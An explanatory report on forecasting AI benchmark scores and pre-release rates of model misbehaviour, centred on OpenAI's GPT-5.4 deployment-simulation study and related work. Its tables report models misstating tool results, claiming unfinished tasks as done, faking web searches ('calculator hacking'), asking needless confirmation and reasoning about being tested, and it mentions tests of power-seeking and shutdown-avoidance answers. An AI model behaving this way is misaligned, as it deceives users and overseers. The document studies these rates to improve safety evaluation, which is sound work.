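
Forecasters tend to predict a benchmark's overall score more accurately than scores on its individual tasks. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study by David Owen, who found that he could predict models' total performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, but not their performance on individual tasks. OpenAI noticed that larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones on a particular HumanEval problem, but the average over a group of problems followed a smooth curve.

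The main reason is that errors partly cancel out. Suppose a benchmark has n tasks, the typical error in predicting each one is s, and the errors have a correlation of ρ with one another. The typical error in predicting the average is then:

s × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If forecasts for 100 tasks are typically wrong by 15 points and the errors are independent, the forecast of the average score is typically wrong by only 1.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, it is typically wrong by 6.8 points. Ruan and colleagues found that training compute was usually a poor predictor of scores on single tasks but worked fairly well for the average of a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. They suspect that this kind of averaging explains the difference.

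Averaging across tasks also hides sudden jumps. If a model's success rate rises sharply at a different level of ability for each task, the overall score will rise gradually.

Multiple-choice questions add another difficulty, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces to the probability that a model gives to wrong answers. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 40%, it will choose that answer when the three wrong ones have 20% each, but not when one of them has 45%. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore needs to know both how the probability of the right answer grows with scale and how the model divides the rest among the wrong answers.

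The difference between totals and single tasks matters for safety because one ability may be enough to cause serious harm. A developer could correctly forecast that its model will complete 60% of a set of hacking exercises and still be wrong about whether the model can complete the most dangerous one.

### Did the forecasters need to understand the model?

Most of these studies compared their forecasts with a baseline. In the table, lower errors are better in the first three rows and higher percentages are better in the last.

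| Forecast | Result | Baseline | Baseline's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, on past scores | Typical error of 9.5 points | Curve based on release date alone | 12.5 points |
| GPT-5, in the study by Park and colleagues | Average error of 14.6 points | Average of all the scores | 23.0 points |
| Human experts in the same study | Average error of 19.6 points | Average of the scores they had to predict | 21.7 points |
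| Wu and Wei, on the next larger model | 72% within 0.02 | Straight line through the last two models | 54% within 0.02 |

All four forecasts beat their baselines, though the human experts did so only narrowly. But a different baseline could make some of them look less impressive. In Wu and Wei's formula for the Qwen2.5 family, the error falls from about 0.084 at 14 billion parameters to 0.070 at 32 billion when there are plenty of examples. If the results had followed the formula, someone who predicted no change from the 14-billion-parameter model would have been within 0.02. The same forecast would fail more often for smaller models, where each increase in size makes a larger difference.

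Pimpale and colleagues' forecast was essentially a trend line. They needed to know how ratings and benchmark scores were related, but nothing about how future models would work. The accuracy of their forecast for SWE-bench Verified mostly shows that progress continued at roughly its recent pace.

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 was also an extrapolation, but it took more expertise. OpenAI had to find a measure of coding ability that followed a simple curve, and train its models consistently enough for the curve to continue. This shows a good understanding of the training process, but it doesn't require knowing how GPT-4 solves a programming problem or what else it might do with the same skill. Ruan and colleagues also relied on an insight, that a few underlying abilities explain scores on many different tests, but it was about models in general.

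GPT-5's successful forecasts depended on knowing what makes a benchmark difficult and how similar models had done before. If a developer can get a better forecast from a language model than from its own experts, an accurate forecast may be very weak evidence of the developer's own understanding.

Extrapolation fails when a trend reverses, as it did on Hindsight Neglect, a task about whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they became larger, so extrapolation would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did much better. If a developer had predicted this reversal and explained the reason in advance, that would have been stronger evidence of understanding than any of the successful extrapolations.

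## Can the rate of harmful behaviour be predicted before release?

A safety forecast has to cover how often a model will misbehave after release, as well as how capable it will be. OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4 is the most detailed public attempt to predict the rate of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues forecast how often the model would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour in ChatGPT, then measured the actual rates.

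### How a simulated deployment works

OpenAI calls its method deployment simulation. It reuses conversations that people have already had with an older model, in five steps:

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
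4. The researchers fix the instructions for a grader, which is itself a language model. The share of replies that it flags for each kind of misbehaviour becomes the forecast.
5. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If the grader flags 50 of 200,000 simulated replies as hateful, for example, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. Some of the grader's mistakes cancel out because the same grader is used for both measurements. A grader that misses half of all hateful replies will probably miss about half in both samples, so the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are too low.

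The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. They used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded temporary chats, business accounts, coding agents and anything with an attached file. The rates therefore describe a large part of ChatGPT's traffic, but not all. The study used about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

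### What OpenAI registered

Eleven of the 20 behaviours concern harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe replies about self-harm. The other nine are mostly kinds of dishonesty. One of these, calculator hacking, appeared with GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched.

The researchers compared the simulation with two baseline forecasts. One was that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, its predecessor. The other used scores on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts and was available for nine kinds of harmful content. To turn a score into a forecast, the researchers fitted a line for each kind of content:

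log(rate in use) = α × log(unsafe rate on the benchmark) + β

They then put GPT-5.4's benchmark result into the formula. This baseline shows how well a reported score can predict behaviour in use, but it is rather fragile because each line has two adjustable numbers and is fitted to only three earlier models.

The team registered three hypotheses:

- The simulation's forecasts would be more accurate than the previous model's rates.
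- They would be more accurate than the forecasts from Challenging Prompts.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

To test the comparisons with the baselines, the researchers used a log score. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N real replies, the score is:

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

The overall score was the average of this value across behaviours, with lower scores being better. Misjudging the rate of a common behaviour by a factor of two raises the score far more than misjudging the rate of a rare one by the same factor.

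The 0.003% threshold comes from the sample size. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 (about 0.003%) should occur about 20 times, and has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten unknown kinds of misbehaviour, the chance of missing one or more that are this common is at most 5%.

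### How close the forecasts came

The table gives rates per 100,000 replies. It shows the team's revised forecasts from April 2026, and the observed rates for GPT-5.4 come from the second and third weeks after its release.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents as true what its reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claims to have finished a task when it has not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
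| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstates or invents results from its tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claims first-hand experience of the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Encourages emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
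| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helps with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Helps with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Reinforces delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
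| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reasons that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Some of these forecasts were accurate. GPT-5.4 misreported its tools' results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. It also correctly predicted large falls in needless requests for confirmation and in remarks about being tested.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was about 21 times as common as predicted. The forecast rate was 1.7, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2, but the actual rate was three times GPT-5.2's. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size currently limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

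Across three releases, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times, which means forecasting 15 or about 6.7 when the true rate is 10. For GPT-5.4, using the previous model's rates as the forecast did almost as well, with the figures in the table giving a median error of about 1.5 times for both methods. The forecasts for all three releases also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. Part of this correlation is easy to achieve because some behaviours are about 100 times as common as others in every model.

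The registered test did not support the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the previous model's rates. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, mainly because of calculator hacking and fabricated facts. The p-value was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time.

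Williams and colleagues put more weight on behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, because those matter most in a decision to release a model. The simulation had a smaller error than the baseline for 8 of these 11 behaviours, but for only 3 of the other 9. Comparing them on large changes favours the simulation, because the baseline assumes no change and so must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 each time. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change. The comparison does show that the simulation can detect large changes.

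The simulation was better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across nine kinds of content and three releases, 13 of the 27 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts for 7. Across all 27, the simulation was right for 20 and Challenging Prompts for 16.

Only four of the 13 large changes happened with GPT-5.4. The simulation was right about all four and the benchmark about two. The other nine come from releases that the researchers analysed in retrospect. Three of the benchmark's six errors concern extremism, on which every model had a perfect score, so the benchmark could not predict a change in either direction. On the other ten changes, the simulation was right nine times and the benchmark seven. The simulation still did better, but ten cases are too few to show by how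 much.

The audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, as the team had predicted. This is reassuring only to the extent that the audit would have found a new kind if there had been one. In a retrospective test, it would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. That is one success with a fairly common behaviour, and Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence.

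### Three versions of the forecasts

Williams and colleagues say they filed their original forecasts before the model's release. The forecasts are dated March 6, but OpenAI dated the model's system card March 5, and the measurement period also implies a March 5 release. A difference in time zones might explain this. The researchers still filed the forecasts several days before the forecast period, which ran from March 12 to March 26.

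After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and used this version for the outcome-blinded forecasts of April 20. They kept the same behaviours, measurement period, hypotheses and tests.

While analysing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. An error in their code had made the forecasts from Challenging Prompts worse than they should have been. Someone had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts into the registration as 74 per 100,000 when it was really 267.7. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation, and the study reports the results with and without the corrections:

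| Stage | Wins against the previous model's rates | p-value | Wins against Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of March 6 | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of April 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from a test that assumes the simulation and the benchmark are equally good, so each of the nine differences between their scores is as likely to favour one as the other. There are 512 ways to assign the differences to the two sides. In the April analysis, three of these were at least as favourable to the simulation as the actual result, which gives a p-value of 3/512, or 0.006. After the corrections, 24 were, which gives 24/512, or 0.047.

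By convention, researchers call a p-value below 0.05 statistically significant. Williams and colleagues nevertheless say nobody should call the final result against Challenging Prompts confirmatory, because they corrected the benchmark's forecasts after seeing the outcomes. A confirmatory test requires researchers to fix the whole analysis in advance. People who know the outcome may search harder for some errors than for others, even if they mean to be fair. Here the correction strengthened the rival forecasts, so the researchers were probably not trying to help their own method.

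GPT-5.4's real rate of fabricated facts was 322.3, so the copying mistake made the baseline, at 74, look much worse than the simulation's forecast of 127.2. The correct baseline of 267.7 was much better than the forecast. Under the study's scoring formula, the mistake accounts for practically all of the change between April and the final analysis in how the simulation compared with the previous model's rates.

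The March forecasts, the only ones made before the measurement period, did not significantly beat either baseline. The claim that the simulation is better than the benchmark therefore depends on the April forecasts. These were a fair blind test of an improved method, but OpenAI did not have them when it decided to release GPT-5.4. In its summary of the study, OpenAI calls the predictions "pre-registered" without mentioning the revision or the corrections.

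OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives the simulated rates OpenAI had at the time for the 11 kinds of harmful content. For harassment, for example, the simulated rate was 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies, and the study later found 63.4. The simulated rates were lower than the rates later observed for 10 of the 11 kinds. Based on the simulated rates, GPT-5.4 would be safer than GPT-5.2 on eight kinds, but on the later figures it was worse on eight. The predicted direction of change was right for only four of the 11.

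This comparison is rough because OpenAI seems to have changed its measurements in between. The card implies a rate of 59.5 for GPT-5.2's disallowed sexual content, while the study gives 88.7. OpenAI described the estimates as a pilot and warned that they were imperfect. It used them mainly to look for serious deterioration, and concluded that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases" in bad behaviour. Extremist content then became more than five times as common, though still below 5 per 100,000. Since OpenAI had not said how large an increase would be "very significant", it is hard to judge whether this conclusion was wrong.

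### Where the errors came from

A simulated deployment can go wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 wrote new replies to its own real conversations. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

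forecast / real rate = (simulation on old conversations / simulation on new conversations) × (simulation on new conversations / real rate)

Only the conversations differ in the left-hand ratio of the product. The right-hand ratio uses conversations from the same release, so a difference there points to a fault in the simulation. The two differences can partly cancel if one makes the forecast too high and the other too low.

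Most of the largest errors came from faults in the simulation. If it had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers think the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT's users, and they say they have since fixed this. This explanation is encouraging, because engineers can improve software more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But the researchers found it after the forecasts had failed, and a new set of registered forecasts would test it much better.

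The conversations also changed over time. The rate of a given misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week with one model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes occurred between models. OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions may have caused some of this variation. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have given better forecasts.

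AI agents are harder to simulate, because one task can involve hundreds of actions that depend on files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They gave this second model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to some online services.

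They tested this approach on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used GPT-5.4 for coding. Another model compared pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick out the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time without the extra materials and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulated rates of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 were also close to the real ones. The researchers then forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but their study does not include the rates observed afterwards.

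### What outsiders can learn from public conversations

Only OpenAI has its users' private conversations, so outsiders can't run the same simulation. They could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which people agreed to share in return for free access to the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had three newer models reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time.

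Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested the idea on five OpenAI models. The simulated rates correlated with the real ones at 0.65, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. Simulations based on WildChat, a public dataset, also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the original conversations came from models that didn't show this behaviour. An outside auditor could therefore have discovered the problem using public data.

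The public data were much less useful for predicting misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks. About two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. For the six behaviours most closely related to agents' work, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the others. A few extreme misses probably account for most of this figure, since the two report an average error of only 3.6 times for all kinds of misalignment. The gap is still serious because the six include the four most common behaviours in the table for GPT-5.4.

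Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. Without that reasoning, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

WildChat, a public collection of conversations, does allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 of its conversations, and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Their ranking agreed almost perfectly with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, for the 11 models that appeared in both. The researchers are unsure whether ordinary conversations reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high or Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults. They also admit that an OpenAI judge could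 favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

Outsiders can use WildChat to make forecasts, but they can't check them because the real rates come from private data. OpenAI could make its forecasts more credible by letting an independent auditor measure the rates after release.

### Failures too rare to simulate

According to OpenAI, the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. This is because a failure with exactly that rate would occur once on average in a sample of 200,000 conversations, and there is a 37% chance that it would not occur at all. Estimates slightly above the limit are also unreliable. The forecast for extremism, 1.3 per 100,000, corresponds to only two or three replies in a sample of that size.

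A model that answers a billion messages a day and fails once in 200,000 would fail 5,000 times a day. Even one failure could be too many if the reply could help someone make a weapon.

Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting for this. For example, if the researchers included conversations about weapons at 100 times their normal frequency, they would count each failure among them as one hundredth of a failure. This wouldn't help with dangers that arise only from abilities the old model lacked, because the old conversations might never call for those abilities.

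### Extrapolating from small samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly from Anthropic, try to forecast failures that do not occur in testing. A model can give different replies to the same prompt, so a prompt that it refuses every time in a test may still have a small probability of producing a harmful reply. They call this the prompt's elicitation probability. It gives a tester more information than a pass or fail, because one passed prompt may have been much closer to failing than another.

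Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows a curve:

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

Here c and k are positive constants that the researchers fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. The curve has the same form as the one OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's coding score, with the number of prompts in place of compute.

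In an invented example, the riskiest prompt in 100 has about a one in nine million chance of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has about a one in 3,000 chance. The negative natural logarithm of this probability has fallen from 16 to 8. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will produce a harmful reply about 1.8% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13.5% of the time. A developer that tested only 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no harmful replies, but could still predict that they would occur with more prompts.

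To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all intended to make a model explain how to produce the substance. They fitted the curve to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For most of these tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than generating and grading thousands of replies.

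The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten, so some of the misses were very large. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the prompts, was wrong by a factor of about 250 on average. When the researchers extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous substances were within a factor of ten. Their method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

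The forecasting method did better at predicting how many prompts would exceed a given level of risk when none had done so in the test. Its typical error on this task was a factor of 6 to 7, while the simpler method was wrong by a factor of at least 2,000.

The researchers also ran a smaller test that was closer to real misuse. They generated at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a key word that would make the instructions useful. Their forecasts of whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases. In another experiment, they gave a model different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where the model had not preferred the bad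 answer in the test.

These were not registered predictions. The researchers already had all the prompts and divided them into test sets and larger sets to be predicted. Both came from the same source, so the experiments don't show what would happen if attackers changed their methods after a release. The larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the test sets, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would be a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the curve could be extended that far, but checking this would be too expensive. Their forecasts also have no margin of error, and a developer would need one to decide whether a predicted risk was low enough.

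Williams and colleagues cite this work as one possible way to improve their simulations, but did not try it on ChatGPT's traffic. No one has yet shown that it can predict a rare failure in real use.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to use simulated deployments since the GPT-5.4 study came out in June 2026. In its September system card for GPT-6 Astra, the company forecast misaligned behaviour using more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. In the simulation, Astra received about 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about the model's use inside the company, because outside users may give it quite different work.

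OpenAI could check this numerical prediction by running the same grader on the work Astra has since done for its staff. It apparently has not published a registration of the forecast or a comparison with what happened. The study of GPT-5.4 therefore still seems to be the only one in which a developer publicly graded registered forecasts.

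## What have evaluators done when predictions turned out wrong?

When a prediction fails, forecasters can publish the miss and look for its cause, change how they forecast, change how they measure, explain the miss away, or do nothing that outsiders can see. Most documented cases come from forecasts of general AI progress, because developers have published very few forecasts about their own models. OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4 is an exception.

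### Publishing the miss and tracing its cause

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that any model would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people made the forecasts on a prediction platform called Hypermind. The first results came a year later.

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
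|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising pictures altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both above the forecasters' 90% ranges. Well-calibrated forecasters would have had only about a 5% chance of missing two or more of the four results, assuming the results were independent. Steinhardt published these misses and admitted that he had expected even lower scores. He also worried that models did worse than predicted only on the robustness benchmark, the one closest to safety.

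The MATH forecast of 12.7% was far too low largely because of the deadline's timing. Researchers announced a score of 50.3% on the day the forecasts closed, when the previous record was about 7%. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast would have been slightly too high.

Forecasters later made a similar mistake about a more dangerous ability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* grades a survey in which people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But for Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of 66% for January 2026 was also much too low, if the two scores are comparable. The survey had collected reasons as well as numbers, so Epoch could read a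 few dozen respondents' explanations to find out what had gone wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced a miss while the forecast still had a year to run. In a survey that closed in December 2025, the median AI expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems soon afterwards, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, and noted that its earlier work had found the same bias on MATH, MMLU and a third benchmark.

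The Forecasting Research Institute also grades its forecasters on other subjects. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that 169 people answered in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, so a developer can't assume that its experts will forecast better than skilled outsiders.

### Changing the forecasting method

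After the failures of 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU, along with his reasons. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU, but neither result surprised him. Two results are too few to show that he was well calibrated.

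Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind his accurate forecast on MATH. He had listed several ways in which models might improve, and most of them happened. But he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data, and that the next record-holder might have less specialised training than the last. The new record-holder had trained on 1.5 billion tokens (pieces of text) of mathematics, compared with 26 billion for the old one. He judged his reasoning to be good but not great. A developer that checked only its final number would miss errors like these, which could make its next forecast less accurate.

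Benjamin Todd, a writer who sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, published a similar review of his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He says he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models had reached 40% a year earlier and 94% by September 2026. He traces his errors to two mistakes. First, many of his forecasts assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but progress kept to the faster one. Second, he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, when on a curve of steady progress it is about as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Adding another two points gives a forecast of 6%, while doubling again gives 8%, and the gap widens quickly after that.

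Todd says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. For example, he predicted that the best model's 80% time horizon (the length of task it completes 80% of the time) would reach six hours by the end of 2026, and this seems to be on track. He chose and graded the examples himself, so they are only weak evidence that his method has improved.

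The panel as a whole seems to have changed less. In a survey that began in April 2026, the median expert predicted a best 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed. The survey also repeated a 2025 question that used a ten-level scale to ask how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Experts who answered both times raised their average by 0.20 levels, and superforecasters by 0.39. These small changes don't necessarily show that the panellists ignored their errors, because benchmark scores are weak evidence about society in 2040.

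Forecasters can also stop relying on a single kind of evidence. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will automate its own development, originally based its model on METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes changes to both the model and the evidence behind it. The predicted dates moved only slightly earlier, but the forecasters say they are somewhat more confident in the new dates. New results are needed to show whether the added confidence is justified.

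### Changing the measure

A forecast can also seem wrong because the measurement is wrong. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake of its own. It was not responding to a failed forecast, but the correction shows how such a change can turn a correct forecast into a miss.

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR tests it on about 230 tasks and fits a curve:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

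Here t is how long a task takes a skilled person, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 71 minutes. If β is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of three hours.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting procedure had penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This lowered the horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Suppose a forecaster had predicted 13 to 16 hours for a model that METR measured at 15. A 20% correction would reduce the measurement to 12 hours, which is outside the predicted range.

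After fixing the mistake, METR fitted several other plausible curves and tested each by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting how the model would do on it. The curve that predicted best had the same slope for every model, and it is not the one METR used for its official estimates. METR also recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 using only tasks that had never been public, and got about 7 hours instead of 12. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks. METR suspects the difference mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

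These changes are large, but the official estimates were already very uncertain, with confidence intervals that often ranged from about half the estimate to about double it. A time-horizon forecast therefore can't be a very precise test of anyone's understanding, whichever curve METR uses.

METR had made a more routine change in January 2026, when it enlarged its set of tasks by 34% and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says this made the estimates for recent models much more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured how long people took on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend in time horizons depends somewhat on the mix of tasks, so a forecast made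 with the old set doesn't strictly apply to results from the new one.

The recorded outcome of a forecast can change even if the benchmark stays the same. After Epoch published its review of the 2025 forecasts, it corrected the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, from 66.3% to 72.6%. The median forecast had been 60%, so the correction doubled the error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

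### When is it legitimate to explain a miss away?

Someone whose prediction fails can nearly always blame the measurement instead of the theory. The philosopher Imre Lakatos accepted that scientists do this and often should. He proposed judging a repair by whether the repaired theory makes new predictions that could prove false. He called research progressive if some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if scientists keep adding excuses that only explain failures they already know about.

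In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted it would be. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and suggested that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. He calculated the unknown planet's position, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune very close to it. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, nearer the sun, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Both explanations were legitimate when he proposed them because astronomers could look for the planets. It would have been illegitimate to keep defending the second explanation by saying that the planet was invisible.

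Meehl took up Lakatos's idea in *Appraising and Amending Theories* and argued that a theory deserves this kind of defence only if it already has a record of risky predictions that came true or nearly did. By that standard, a developer could justifiably blame its grader for an error if most of its last ten narrow forecasts were right, but not if this was its first published forecast.

Steinhardt tested the excuses for the failed forecasts of 2022 much as Lakatos recommended. The prizes were small, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could give. If these were the main causes, forecasters with better pay and better software should have done well. Steinhardt had paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score, using software without the limit. The 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026, so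 the excuses do not explain much of the error on MATH. They may explain more of the error on MMLU, where Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that the limit had caused his own miss.

A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's post offered another excuse, this time for the panel's forecast of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro. The reader wrote that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one, so the reader thought the progress was smaller than it looked. With so few problems, a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five about 5% of the time. But if luck explains the result, scores on later sets should tend to fall back. Todd puts the best score by the end of 2025 at 53%, which counts against the excuse if his figure comes from a comparable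 set of problems.

A harder case is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* says that 80% time horizons were growing at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the original graph. It adds that the graph contained an error, and that progress was at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the model the project had at the time. If the model really gave that prediction in April 2025, its success is some evidence that the forecasters understood the trend, but the prediction readers saw was wrong. The forecasters were right to report both figures, and their model can still fail in later years.

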